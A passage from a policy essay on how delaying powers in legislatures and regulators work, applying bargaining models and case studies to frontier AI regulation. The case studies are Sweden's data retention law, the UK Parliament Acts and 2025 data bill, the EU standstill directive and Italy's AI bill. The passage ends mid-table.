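A rule-maker facing an absolute veto gets nothing if it refuses to deal, so it would concede almost all of V. A delay has the same force when (1 − q)dᵀ is close to zero. That happens when the rule will almost certainly die during the wait, as happened to the decrees Louis XVI refused, or when a late rule is nearly worthless. Suppose the regulator wrote its testing duty mainly to catch one model due for release in week ten. A three-month delay would then be a veto in practice, even if the duty were sure to take effect in week fourteen. Whether a delay amounts to a veto therefore depends on the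 rule as well as the length of the delay.

When a delay happens can matter more than how long it lasts. In the table, a three-month delay across an election that the rule-maker has a 30% chance of losing is worth 32, over three times as much as a full year in quiet times. A body that can choose when to start its delay is more powerful than one that must act as soon as it receives a rule, because it can wait for the election. Near an election, the two sides may not reach a bargain at all. *Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power*, a paper in game theory, describes conditions under which an approaching election causes long gridlock, even though adopting a policy at once would be efficient.

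How much a delay hurts the regulator also depends on which law applies in the meantime. The legal essay *Statutory Hammers* (2026) claims that regulated parties in the United States now have unprecedented power to delay or derail agency rules, and proposes that Congress write strong default rules into its statutes. For instance, Congress might require tests for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP until the regulator has a different threshold in force. A delay would then leave the strict default in place, so a regulator that wanted to raise the threshold would lose little by waiting, while the companies would want the change made quickly.

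### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the most a regulator would give up to avoid a delay. A regulator willing to give up 37 would much rather give up 5, and the actual amount depends partly on who makes the offers. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, describe a result by David Primo that fits poorly with the argument about patience. In his model, one side makes every offer and the other can only accept or veto it. If both know each other's preferences, repeating the game doesn't change the outcome, even when one side is far more patient. The proposer still offers just enough to make the other side accept.

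Primo's model concerns a veto that can last forever, so it doesn't apply exactly to a delay. But it suggests that a council that cannot propose amendments will win less than the upper houses in Tsebelis and Money's model, which make their own offers. What the council can win will also depend on how much it likes the old law. If it supports the lower threshold and only wants a better definition of training, the delay would hurt it too, so the regulator might not believe its threat to delay. A council sympathetic to the companies would welcome every extra month under the old threshold, so its threat would be much easier to believe. The power to delay therefore gives the most leverage to those who like the new rule least, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that bargaining will improve rules.

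The formula also assumes that each side knows how patient the other is. If they did, they would settle immediately and the council would never need to use its power. Cameron and McCarty likewise argue that when everyone knows everyone else's preferences, presidents veto nothing, but the threat of a veto still changes the bills that Congress passes. So counting a council's delays would not show how much influence it has. A council that had delayed nothing in five years might be irrelevant, or it might have got what it wanted in private every time.

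Each side has to guess how patient the other is, and each has a reason to mislead the other. A regulator will claim that it can easily wait. In an example from *Bicameral Negotiations*, a senate that wants a small deficit can open by demanding no deficit. In *The outcomes of intercameral bargaining*, another chapter of their book, Tsebelis and Money predict that bills will go through more rounds when one house is unsure how impatient the other is. French data from 1959 to 1986 fitted the prediction. But Tsebelis and Money couldn't observe impatience directly, so they used the strength and breadth of the governing coalition as a stand-in, and these might have affected the bargaining in other ways. They also treated each house's patience as fairly constant, though they admitted that the same assembly may be desperate to pass one bill and indifferent to another.

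Tsebelis and Money followed six French laws, passed between 1971 and 1981, from one chamber to the other to check that impatience was the cause. According to Wikisum's *Tsebelis and Money*, an archived set of graduate students' notes that its host does not vouch for, they admitted that six cases were too few to establish a cause. The theory is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than its reputation might suggest.

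Even if the formula were exactly right, it would not show whether the concession improves the rule. The regulator could give up the same 37 points by correcting a bad estimate of the danger or by exempting one well-connected company.

### Finding errors

A body can also change a rule by showing the rule-maker that part of it won't work. A regulator that wants its rule to succeed should welcome the correction, and might accept it even if it were in no hurry.

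Suppose the draft threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to each training run. A council member notices that a company could train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, stop, and then train it with another 6 × 10²⁴. The model would have used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but neither run would have exceeded the threshold. The regulator adds a sentence to count all the computation used to build a model. Both bodies are better off than under the first draft, and the council lets the rule through in week three.

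Scrutiny of this kind takes time, and governments can easily leave too little for it. Rogers (2026), in *Parliamentary Rules in Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design*, describes how governments in El Salvador, Hungary and Poland used urgent procedures to pass constitutional amendments and sweeping reforms within days, bypassing committees and consultation. Those governments were weakening democracy, and most regulators who rush a rule have better motives, but an honest official with two weeks to write a threshold will also miss things. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue more generally that legislatures should use timing rules to reduce failures of deliberation.

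It is less clear that the body needs a power to delay. An advisory panel or anyone answering a public consultation could also have spotted the gap between the two training runs. A delay adds most when the regulator would rather not listen, perhaps because the mistake is embarrassing or someone senior has already announced the date. The regulator then can't avoid the council's objection by rushing the rule into force.

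A delaying body may also be more candid than some of the people who answer consultations. *Statutory Hammers* reports that participants in US consultations increasingly use their comments to preserve "gotchas" for a later lawsuit rather than to shape the policy. A council that cannot veto the rule gains little by withholding an error it has found. The companies that brief it might still withhold errors, since they can go to court after the delay ends.

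Expertise is the main rival to Tsebelis and Money's explanation of why weak upper houses have influence. According to Wikisum, they thought they had refuted the expertise explanation. The 1974 broadcasting bill does look more like a case of bargaining than of expertise, because ten days is little time to find out what is wrong with a law. But six laws are too few to settle the question for France, let alone for frontier AI, where a small technical misunderstanding could ruin a rule. To make much use of a delay, the council would need access to the regulator's evidence and people who could find such misunderstandings.

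### Publicity

A delay gives journalists, campaigners and voters time to notice a rule before it takes effect. If the council has to publish its reasons, the rule-maker must answer them or be seen ignoring them. Rogers lists the chance to mobilise among the things an opposition loses when procedure is hurried. In Poland, the governing majority once limited speeches to thirty seconds, which left little time to explain a bill to parliament, let alone to the public.

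Publicity works by changing what the rule-maker wants. A legislator who expected praise for a threshold may find that local universities hate it, and decide that the rule is worth 60 to her rather than 100. This only works if she cares what her critics think. An elected legislature usually does, but an agency may care more about what its minister thinks. The public also has to be interested in the subject. A ban on open release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) might be in the news for a month, but few voters will have a view on whether a threshold should be 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of the people following that question during the delay will work for AI companies.

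The attention can also hurt the delaying body. Cameron and McCarty describe a "blame game" model, by Tim Groseclose and McCarty, in which Congress deliberately sends the president a bill he will veto, giving up the chance of a new law to show voters that he is more extreme than they thought. The model predicts that a president's popularity will fall after such a veto, and Groseclose and McCarty found support for this in approval ratings. A legislature could do the same to the council by passing a popular testing rule shortly before an election, without consulting anyone, in the hope that the council would delay it and appear to side with the industry. This works only if voters are unsure where the other side stands, so a new council that few people had heard of would be an easy target.

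The council's own members may want the attention too. Cristina Fasone, in *Legislatures as Hostages of Obstructionism* (2016), argues that growing media coverage has encouraged minority parties to obstruct bills to get their opposition noticed. A council member with political ambitions could find a delay useful even with no error to report or amendment to request.

### Running out the time

If a rule has to pass by a certain date, a body can sometimes defeat it by delaying it until then, without persuading or bargaining with anybody. A British bill to legalise assisted dying for terminally ill adults in England and Wales failed this way in April 2026. It was a private member's bill, meaning that an individual legislator rather than the government had introduced it, and Parliament cannot carry such bills over from one session to the next. The elected House of Commons had backed it the previous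 June, and the unelected House of Lords began examining it in committee on 14 November. According to the Institute for Government, members tabled over 1,200 amendments, and the bill ran out of time after fourteen days of committee debate.

The Lords never voted on the bill. Vibe 107.6, a local radio station, reported that seven peers had tabled or sponsored more than 800 of the amendments. Euronews (2026) reported that Charlie Falconer, the bill's sponsor in the Lords, accused its opponents of "pure obstructionism". They could answer that a law on helping people to die deserves slow and careful reading, and the number of amendments doesn't prove bad faith. Whatever their motives, a few members of a house that can only delay most bills had stopped this one for the session.

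Supporters have since reintroduced the assisted dying bill. England (2026), in *The assisted dying bill*, examines whether they could use the Parliament Act, which lets the Commons pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay. If they can, the peers will only have delayed the bill. But the Commons has to find time for it again, and a private member has much less control over the timetable than a government does.

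In the formula, a deadline like the end of a session raises q even if the rule-maker stays in power, and the increase will be larger for some rules than for others. Cameron and McCarty report Cameron's argument that minor bills are "brittle", meaning that they are unlikely to return to the agenda after a presidential veto, while important bills have powerful advocates who will bring them back. A frontier AI law with national attention might therefore be reintroduced if the session ends before it passes, while a two-line correction to how developers count computation might not be, even though it could matter more for safety.

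Some rules have no such deadline. Under the EU's procedure for changing its compute threshold, a change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, so neither can defeat it by debating until a session ends. Whether a body can defeat a rule through delay alone depends mostly on whether the rule-maker must act again afterward.

### Does a power to delay reward obstruction?

*The Strange Revival of Bicameralism* repeats critics' long-standing charge that upper houses frustrate the popular will more often than they contribute "constructive, salutary delay". Fasone argues that a small party in a coalition government can gain influence and visibility by threatening to delay debates or by tabling large numbers of amendments. If obstruction brings these benefits, people will obstruct good rules as readily as bad ones. The bargaining formula supports her argument, since it does not require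 the delaying body to have a valid objection.

The usual reply is that a fixed limit on delay caps what an obstructive body can extract. With a limit of one year, d at 0.9 and no risk that the rule dies, the body can get at most 10 out of 100, however stubborn it is. A body that could delay forever might get nearly everything. Rogers similarly recommends giving a parliamentary opposition more power to examine what the government does, without adding much to its power to block.

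I think that reply is right as far as it goes, but the cap has to be real.

The body must not be able to delay the same rule twice, because a second year would raise the 10 to 19, and five years in a row would raise it to 41. The rule should also take effect automatically when the delay ends, so the rule-maker doesn't have to find another slot in a crowded timetable. The assisted dying bill had no such protection. Even then, an election during the delay could bring in a government that drops the rule, and limiting the length of the delay would not remove that risk entirely.

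Italy's experience suggests another weakness, which is that governments may avoid a procedure that is often delayed. Small parties there used to hold up bills with marathon speeches, and in 1990 parliament began to give each bill a fixed amount of time, divided among the government and the parties. Fasone reports that the Chamber of Deputies later relaxed these limits and never enforced them for decree-laws, which are government decrees that take effect at once and lapse unless parliament converts them into statutes within sixty days. Governments came to use such decrees routinely in place of ordinary bills, partly because decades of obstruction had made ordinary legislation so slow. A regulator that faced a three-month delay on every formal threshold might similarly write to AI companies one at a time or publish "guidance" that the council had no power to delay.

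## What happened when parliaments delayed laws on technology?

In 2011, a minority of Swedish members of parliament delayed a law on phone and internet records by a year. In 2025, the British House of Lords delayed a data bill by about five weeks, hoping to make companies disclose what they train AI models on. The British dispute is probably the closest example so far of using delay to influence a rule on training AI, although the Lords had more than a delaying power over that bill.

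### Sweden's data retention law

The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 was meant to help police investigate serious crime. It required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. It did not cover the content of calls or messages. Each member state had until 15 September 2007 to pass its own law carrying out the Directive.

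Sweden was late with the law long before the minority intervened. An official inquiry proposed it in November 2007, but the government did not send parliament a bill until December 2010. Privacy had become a heated subject in the 2009 European elections. According to *Traffic data retention decided in Parliament* (2012), a note from the Swedish technology trade association TechSverige, the parties that favoured the law put it off until after the 2010 national election for tactical reasons. By then the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled that Sweden was in breach.

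The bill then came under an unusual provision of the Swedish constitution. Article 22 of the chapter on rights, in ICL's *Instrument of Government* (2015), lets any ten of the 349 members of parliament move to hold a bill for at least twelve months if the bill limits certain rights. The period runs from the day the first committee report on the bill reaches the chamber. Parliament can avoid the wait by rejecting the bill or by passing it at once with five-sixths of the votes cast. So ten members can start a delay, but they need just over a sixth of those voting to sustain it. After the twelve months, parliament has to vote again, and an ordinary majority can pass the bill.

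The rights in question include freedom of expression, assembly and movement, and protection against body searches and surveillance. Article 22 exempts bills that only extend an existing law by up to two years, and bills concerned only with official secrecy, house searches, or imprisonment for a particular act. Parliament's Committee on the Constitution decides whether a bill is covered.

Most frontier AI rules would probably fall outside this Swedish provision. A compute threshold limits a company's freedom to do business, which is protected by a different article of the constitution that a minority can't use to delay a law. A law that made AI companies store everyone's chatbot conversations for the police would be much more likely to qualify for a delay. The minority couldn't delay a later repeal of that law, because ending surveillance doesn't limit anyone's rights. A designated committee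 decides unclear cases.

On 16 March 2011, 281 members voted to adopt the data retention bill, 62 voted to postpone it and six were absent, according to TechSverige's *IT&Telecom companies comment on Parliament's decision on the Data Retention Directive* (2011). Adopting it without delay required five-sixths of the 343 votes cast, or 286, so its supporters were five short and had to wait a year. The Left Party and the Greens led the opposition. The Local, an English-language news site, reported that they reached the 58 votes they needed with help from the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party.

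### What the extra year changed

The Greens wanted to use the year to change the Directive itself. Maria Ferm, one of their members, opened the debate by calling on the government to try to renegotiate it in the EU while the bill waited. That September, Ferm, Eriksson and colleagues (2011) proposed a motion asking the government to work with other countries sceptical of EU surveillance policy. They also suggested that Sweden might use its constitution to declare the Directive invalid, as they said Romania had done. The justice committee advised parliament to reject the motion.

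The bill hardly changed. Justitieutskottet's *Lagring av trafikuppgifter för brottsbekämpande ändamål*, the justice committee's report of March 2011, describes it as it stood before the vote. A year later the committee published a second report under the same title and found no reason to depart from its earlier view. It dropped a definition of telephony that another law had made redundant, changed a word to match, made a few editorial corrections, and moved the start date from 1 July 2011 to 1 May 2012. The bill still required companies to keep records for six months, and it still went beyond the Directive by covering failed calls and the location of a mobile phone at the end of a call. Parliament passed it on 21 March 2012.

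The delay also unintentionally stopped a minor amendment to the code of court procedure that came with the bill. The amendment could not be postponed with the bill, so it fell, as Westerberg and Christoffersson (2011) notified the government in *Riksdagsskrivelse 2010/11:189*. The committee had to propose it again in 2012.

Parliament made its only substantial improvement to the bill through ordinary committee work, before the year-long delay began. In its first report, the justice committee added a requirement that the government submit its regulations on protecting the stored data for parliament to review. The constitution committee had suggested the requirement, and the four governing parties opposed it.

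More scrutiny in Sweden might not have helped. The Council on Legislation, a panel of judges that reviews bills before parliament sees them, had already found the intrusion into privacy defensible, and the constitution committee agreed. Both based their reasoning partly on the Directive, which fixed most of the law's content and which neither could change. The minority's main dispute was with the EU institutions, and a delay in the Swedish parliament put little pressure on them.

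The year's delay nearly coincided with a change of mind at the European Commission. In April 2011, a month into the delay, the Commission published an overdue evaluation of the Directive. The Commission concluded that the records were valuable to the police, but said it would propose changes. By March 2012, Swedish officials expected a proposal between June and September. The Commission then put off its review, as the digital rights network EDRi's *EC goes after governments for not implementing data retention* (2013) reported, so waiting another six months would probably not have helped. The justice committee was anxious to finish anyway, because the Commission had taken Sweden back to court.

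### The fine and the annulment

The Commission asked the Court of Justice to make Sweden pay €9,597 for each day since the first judgment against it, in February 2010. It also asked for €40,947 for each day that Sweden remained in breach after a second judgment, but dropped this claim once parliament had passed the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber), 30 May 2013* (2013), in case C-270/11, ordered Sweden to pay a lump sum of €3 million.

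Sweden had argued that it faced extraordinary difficulties with its legislative procedure and a hard choice between privacy and fighting crime. The Court held that a member state cannot use its domestic legal order, including the decision to postpone the bill, to excuse a breach of EU law. European Commission officials had argued more bluntly in an internal note, *Infringement proceedings against Sweden for non-compliance with Directive 2006/24/EC* (2011), that the constitutional delay was an ordinary part of Swedish lawmaking, so Sweden should have allowed for it from the start.

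The minority's share of the €3 million fine is hard to work out. Sweden remained in breach for almost 27 months after the first judgment, and the law would have started ten months earlier without the postponement. On that basis, the minority caused ten twenty-sevenths of the fine, or about €1.1 million. But the Commission decided to sue three weeks after the vote, and it might not have sued at all if parliament had passed the bill that day. If so, the minority caused the whole fine. Even €3 million is much less than people feared in 2011, when The Register's *Sweden postpones EU data retention directive, faces court, fines* put the possible fine at between €17 million and €68 million.

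The delay also did harm that the court could not quantify. Swedish phone companies already kept some records for their own purposes, and the police could obtain them, but the companies decided what to keep. Nobody seems to have measured how many investigations suffered because other records were missing. The Commission claimed that Swedish companies had gained an unfair advantage by not having to pay for storage, but the Court found this unproven.

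On 8 April 2014, the same Court annulled the Directive (Klamberg, 2014). The minority had argued that storing records about everybody, suspected of a crime or not, violated basic rights, and the Court agreed that the Directive went too far. So the minority had been right about the main issue, and the panel of judges and the parliamentary committees had been wrong.

The annulment came about because Irish and Austrian courts had sent the question to the Court of Justice in 2012, not because of the minority's delay. Constitutional courts in Germany and the Czech Republic had already struck down their own countries' data retention laws. Courts that could strike down a law therefore achieved much more than a minority that could only postpone one.

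The minority's delay gave Swedish companies ten more months without a duty to store the data. The law had been in force for 23 months when the Court annulled the Directive, and it would have been 33 if the law had started on time. Even if the minority caused the entire fine, the delay cost about 30 cents per person in Sweden. Someone who thinks mass storage of phone records is a serious wrong may think the delay was worth that. But it did little to improve the law, because parliament passed almost the same law it had postponed.

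One good decision also does not show that a sixth of a parliament usually has good judgment. The same rule would have let 62 members postpone a surveillance law that every court later upheld.

### How the Parliament Acts work

The British House of Lords could once veto legislation. It blocked a budget in 1909, and the dispute led to the Parliament Act 1911, which replaced its veto over most bills with a power to delay them by about two years. A second Act in 1949 reduced the delay to about one year. According to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*, the principle is that the Lords may ask the Commons to think again, but the elected house should get its way in the end.

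Passing a bill without the Lords' consent takes five steps, which the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019), a guide for the government's own lawyers, explains in detail:

1. The Commons passes the bill and sends it to the Lords at least a month before the parliamentary session ends.
2. The Lords rejects the bill. Voting it down counts as rejection, and so does running out of time or insisting on amendments that the Commons refuses.
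3. In the next session, the Commons passes the same bill again. This must be at least a year after the bill's second reading, the debate on its general principles, in the Commons in the first session.
4. The Lords again receives the bill at least a month before the session ends, and rejects it again.
5. The Speaker of the Commons certifies that the bill has met these conditions, and it goes to the monarch for assent.

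The Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), a guide from a charity that studies parliament, puts the minimum delay the Lords can impose at thirteen months. The delay can be much longer, because a second attempt to pass the bill has to wait for a new session, and the government largely decides when that begins. The session that opened in July 2024 lasted until spring 2026, so if the Lords had rejected a Commons bill in February 2025, the Commons could not have begun its second attempt until May 2026.

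Only seven bills have become law this way, none of them about technology. The first three were the Irish home rule and Welsh church bills of 1914 and the Parliament Act 1949. The other four dealt with war crimes, European elections, the age of consent and, in 2004, hunting with dogs. Three other times, a government brought a bill back for a second session and the Lords gave in. The Hansard Society points out that the Lords will often back down in the first session because it knows it can lose in the second, and that nobody can reliably count those cases.

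Sometimes the government gives in instead. In March 2007 the Lords rejected a bill to let judges try fraud cases without a jury. According to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, the Attorney General had warned the Lords during the debate that ministers would reintroduce the bill unchanged the following session. Ministers never did, so the Lords' power to delay was enough to stop it.

The Acts also make it harder to use the delay to correct mistakes. The Commons must pass the same bill twice, although it may add amendments the Lords made the first time and changes that the passage of time has made necessary. It may suggest other amendments, but these take effect only if the Lords agrees.

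Suppose MPs pass a bill with a compute threshold and then discover, during the delay, that companies could avoid it by splitting training into two runs. If the Lords won't accept a correction, MPs can either keep the loophole and override the Lords on time, or close it and start the procedure again. The Swedish committee avoided this problem because it could revise the postponed bill before parliament voted again.

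The Lords' power varies with the type of bill. The Lords can delay a money bill, which deals only with taxes or public spending, for one month. They have an absolute veto over a bill to extend a parliament beyond five years. They can also veto any bill that begins in the Lords, because the procedure for overriding them requires the Commons to send them the bill in two sessions.

The Acts do not cover secondary legislation either, meaning the detailed regulations that ministers make under powers in an existing Act. Where regulations need the approval of both houses, the Lords can refuse it, though it very rarely does, and the Commons has no procedure to override the refusal. If Britain adopted a compute threshold, ministers would probably want it in regulations so that they could update it without passing a new Act. In law, the Lords could then veto each new threshold, although it could only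 have delayed the original Act.

### AI and copyright in 2025

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was mainly a reform of British data protection law, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. Beeban Kidron, a member of the Lords who belongs to no party and chairs 5Rights, a foundation that campaigns for children's rights online, turned it into a fight about AI. She objected that AI companies were using artists' work without paying, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Parliamentary ping-pong on DUAB continues*. An author who can't find out whether a company trained its model on her novel will struggle to demand payment, so Kidron wanted companies to disclose what they had used. Her proposal would have tightened the rules on training AI models.

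The Lords passed an early version of Kidron's proposal, and the government removed it in a Commons committee in March 2025, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues*. From May the two houses sent the bill back and forth, and she asked for less each time.

The first version in these exchanges, Amendment 49B, would have required AI companies to publish details of the copyright works they trained on and the bots they used to collect them, with enforcement measures within twelve months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Bill requiring inquiry into use of copyright works* (2025). The Commons rejected it on 14 May. Chris Bryant, the minister in charge, argued that this was the wrong bill for it and that the government should deal with AI and copyright as a whole, according to Beyond the Vote's *Division No. 200* (2025).

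Amendment 49D would have given ministers more time, requiring them to present draft regulations to parliament within six months of publishing a report on AI and copyright. The Commons rejected it on 22 May. The only official reason, printed in House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), was that the amendment would cost public money. By convention the Lords does not insist on an amendment that the Commons has rejected on these grounds, but it can propose a different one.

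So the Lords proposed Amendment 49F, which would have required a statement and a draft bill. Within three months of the report, the technology secretary would have had to tell the Commons how much copyright infringement was taking place, among other things. The Lords passed it by 242 votes to 116 on 2 June, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The Commons rejected it the next day by 317 to 185, according to the Labour MP Vaz's website (2025). The Lords insisted on it again on 4 June, then accepted the government's final offer on 11 June.

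The government gave up little. It had already agreed to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development within twelve months. It now promised both within nine months, and a progress statement within six. The Commons had rejected the transparency amendments (Hogan Lovells, 2025), so no AI company had to disclose anything. Lewis Silkin (2025) reported that the technology secretary had also committed to draft legislation on transparency, but the Commons had rejected Amendment 49F, which would have required it.

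Kidron did gain attention for the issue. Elton John and other well-known entertainers had backed her campaign, and ministers had to defend their position repeatedly. On 22 May, the Conservative MP Julian Lewis suggested in debate that without the Lords' persistence the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, might not have felt the need to set out his alternatives in such detail. Kyle acknowledged the point, according to Lewis (2025), in *DSIT*. But repetition has limits. By the third round Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives in the Lords, said that if the minister had not yet grasped the strength of feeling, it might be too late. A Conservative MP compared the debates to the film *Groundhog Day*.

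### Why the Lords accepted so little

The Parliament Acts could not have applied to this bill, because it began in the Lords, as UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) records. By introducing it there, the government had given the Lords an absolute veto over it. If the Lords had refused to give way, the bill would have failed, and the government would have had to introduce a new one in the Commons before the thirteen months could begin to run.

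The bargaining formula would predict a large concession to anyone with a veto, but the government evidently did not expect the Lords to use theirs. If the unelected Lords had rejected a government bill, they would have invited a dispute about their own powers, and a minister warned them on 2 June that the industries involved wanted "certainty, not constitutional crises", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Rejecting the bill would also have meant losing measures that its critics wanted. The bill contained new provisions on fake intimate images, and Kidron herself had welcomed a measure on researchers' access to data when the debate began, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024).

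The delay did less harm than Sweden's, and the exchanges between the houses lasted five weeks, according to Hogan Lovells. Most of the harm was unrelated to AI, because the data protection reforms and the provisions on intimate images had to wait too. Lewis Silkin reported that the delay was also beginning to cause concern in the EU, where the Commission was deciding whether personal data could continue to flow freely to Britain.

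### Later British policy

The Act became law on 19 June 2025. The progress statement was therefore due in mid-December 2025, and the assessment and the report in mid-March 2026. The deal required ministers to publish these documents but not to follow them with a rule.

It was also unclear for a few days what ministers could do next. During the final debate, Maggie Jones, the minister for the bill in the Lords, answered a question about whether the government could legislate on transparency later. On 16 June, Jones (2025) corrected her answer in *Letter from Baroness Jones to Lord Forsyth*, explaining that she might have implied that the government already had a specific statutory power to do so. Without such a power, a disclosure duty would generally need a new Act, and the Lords had just stopped delaying the bill that could have included the duty.

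In July 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told the Lords that the government was looking at a broader AI bill and would consult on it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Kidron debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2025). It is hard to credit Kidron's amendments with this, since the bill was to cover AI much more widely. Their clearest effect on policy was to bring the government's reports forward by three months.

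### Comparing the two delays

Neither delay changed what companies had to do once the law was in force. In Sweden, companies had to store the same records for the same six months, and in Britain, AI developers had no new duties. The Swedish minority did postpone a duty on companies by ten months. The Lords could not do this because the duty they cared about did not yet exist.

The Lords got new wording into the Act partly because it could propose amendments. Each time the Commons refused one, the Lords could offer a milder one, until they reached a version both could accept. Article 22 let the Swedish minority delay the law for a year but gave it no way to end the delay early in return for a shorter storage period, so the majority waited out the year.

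But Sweden's fixed period gave everyone a date to plan around. The British exchanges could have ended on any day between mid-May and the bill's failure, and the pressure came mostly from that uncertainty. A council that could delay frontier AI rules for three months would resemble the Swedish minority more than the Lords, unless its founding law also let it propose amendments and lift the delay when the regulator accepted one.

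That would give the council more influence, but also more opportunity to use the Lords' tactic. Kidron's supporters had no great objection to most of the data bill, but they held it up because it was the bill they were considering and they wanted something else. A council could likewise delay an uncontroversial change to incident reporting until the regulator promised a stricter rule on releasing models. To prevent this, the law could require each objection to concern the rule being delayed, and someone other than the council would have to decide whether it did.

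## Can a delay work on rules that cross borders?

The Swedish minority and the British Lords delayed laws inside their own countries, where a constitution set out what happened next. A delay that governments promise each other is harder to enforce. If the United States promised China that it would wait three months before changing a rule on frontier AI, then changed it after one month, it isn't obvious who could do anything about it.

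Governments already delay each other's rules. EU members must hold back new national rules on products and online services for at least three months, and judges won't apply a rule if the government didn't wait. Countries have ten months to reject changes to the global rules on disease outbreaks. In October 2025, governments voted to delay a carbon price on shipping for a year, and they have since delayed it again.

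### The EU standstill

Under *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015), an EU government that wants to set technical requirements for a product or an online service must send its draft and its reasons to the European Commission while it can still make substantial changes. The Commission forwards the draft to the other member states. The government may not adopt the draft for three months from the day the Commission received it. The aim is to catch rules that would obstruct trade within the EU, such as a labelling requirement that only local firms could easily meet.

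During those months the Commission or any other member state can send comments, which the government must take into account as far as possible. They can also send a "detailed opinion", a formal claim that the rule may obstruct trade, which lengthens the wait. The government must then report what it intends to do in response. The table gives the total wait in months from the day the Commission received the draft.

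| What happens during the wait | Rules on goods | Rules on online services |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts, or others send only comments | 3 | 3 |
| The Commission or a member state sends a detailed opinion | 6 | 4 |
| The Commission announces that it will propose an EU law on the matter | 12 | No extension |
| The Commission finds that an EU proposal already covers the matter | 12 | 12 |
| The Council then adopts its first position on that EU law | 18 | 18 |

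Portugal could therefore make Germany wait four months to adopt a rule on chatbots, even if every other country supported the rule. In the fifth month Germany could adopt it unchanged, after explaining why it had not followed Portugal's advice. The Commission could still sue, but it would have to convince the Court of Justice that the rule broke EU law. Any single member state can extend the standstill, but nobody can use it to stop a rule for good.

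The waits of 12 and 18 months protect laws that the EU is preparing. Suppose the Commission proposed new duties for frontier developers in January 2027 and received draft Spanish rules on the same matter the next month. Spain would have to wait until February 2028, or until August 2028 if the Council had adopted its first position in the meantime. The wait would end early if the Commission withdrew its proposal or the EU adopted the law.

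A government can skip the standstill for urgent reasons that arise from serious and unforeseeable circumstances, such as a threat to public health or safety. It must explain the urgency, and the Commission can act against misuse. The requirement that circumstances be "unforeseeable" could be hard to meet for rules on AI. A government would probably qualify if its officials discovered that a chatbot already on sale could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. But if they found only that new models had become as dangerous as experts had long predicted, the Commission could answer that the government should have started earlier.

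A government that adds requirements to its draft or brings forward the start date must notify it again, which restarts the three-month wait. It usually doesn't have to do so if it softens the draft, unless the change significantly alters the rule's scope. Governments therefore have a reason to notify the strictest version they might want and soften it later.

The directive would cover some frontier AI rules but perhaps not others. It applies to rules aimed at services that people normally pay for and request individually online, and access to a large model through a chatbot or programming interface fits that description well. It is less clear whether the directive covers rules on training. It covers production methods that affect a product's characteristics, but it defines a product as something industrially manufactured or agricultural, and lawyers could dispute whether a trained model is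 either. National measures that only carry out binding EU law are exempt, so a decree that only applied the AI Act would not have to wait.

### Why governments wait

The directive sets no penalty for a government that adopts a rule too early. The EU's Court of Justice supplied one in 1996, in a case about Belgian burglar alarms. Two competitors of CIA Security asked a court to stop the company from trading because its alarm lacked an approval that Belgian rules required. Belgium had never notified those rules to the Commission. The Court of Justice held that national judges must refuse to apply a technical rule against a person or company if the government has not notified it.

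Four years later the Court extended this to rules that a government had notified but adopted before the standstill ended. Italy had notified a law on stating the origin of olive oil, then passed it during the standstill. An Italian firm refused a delivery of Unilever's olive oil because the labels did not meet the new law. The Court held that the Italian judge had to ignore the law, even though the case was a dispute between two companies over an unpaid bill. The European Commission's guide to the directive lists the inapplicability of un-notified rules in its chapter on how individuals and industry can react.

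So nobody in another government has to complain, threaten or retaliate. Any company that the rule harms can raise the missing notification in an ordinary court, possibly years later. A government that rushes a rule gains little, because it can't enforce it. Losing the ability to enforce a rule probably deters governments better than a fine would, at least when they care about the rule. Sweden had to pay €3 million for passing its data retention law late, but by then its companies had gone years without having to retain data.

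However, the remedy works well only against restrictions. If a government repeals a restriction too early, a judge has no new duty to disregard, and the companies freed from the old rule have no reason to sue. Someone else, such as a competitor or a safety group, would need the right to ask a court to keep that rule in force. This problem matters little in the EU, where restrictions cause most obstacles to trade, but it would matter under a treaty on frontier AI because a hasty relaxation might be the most dangerous change a government could make.

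### Italy's AI bill

The Italian government drafted a bill on AI in the spring of 2024, before the EU had formally adopted its AI Act. Agrati (2025) recounts in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* that Italy notified the bill, and in particular two technical provisions, on 2 August 2024. One directed public bodies to favour AI suppliers that kept "critical data" in data centres in Italy. The other required a visible "IA" mark (for *intelligenza artificiale*) at the start and end of programmes made or altered with AI, and required video platforms to let users declare any use of AI in their uploads.

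The Commission replied with a detailed opinion on 4 November, although the law firm Hogan Lovells dates it 5 November. *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* (Burelli, 2025) confirms that the Commission issued the opinion under the standstill directive rather than under any power in the AI Act. The Commission seems to have used all the time it had, since three months from 2 August ended on a Saturday and 4 November was the following Monday.

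The opinion extended Italy's wait to 2 December 2024 for any provision that counted as a rule on services, and to 2 February 2025 for any other technical rule. Parliament took longer than that in either case, so the standstill did not delay the law. The Senate first passed the bill on 20 March 2025, the Chamber of Deputies amended it in June, and the Senate gave its final approval on 17 September, according to the law firm Withers.

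The bill changed considerably along the way. The table compares the version that Italy notified with the law that parliament adopted.

| Subject | Bill notified in August 2024 | Law adopted in September 2025 | Did the detailed opinion object? |
|---|---|---|---|
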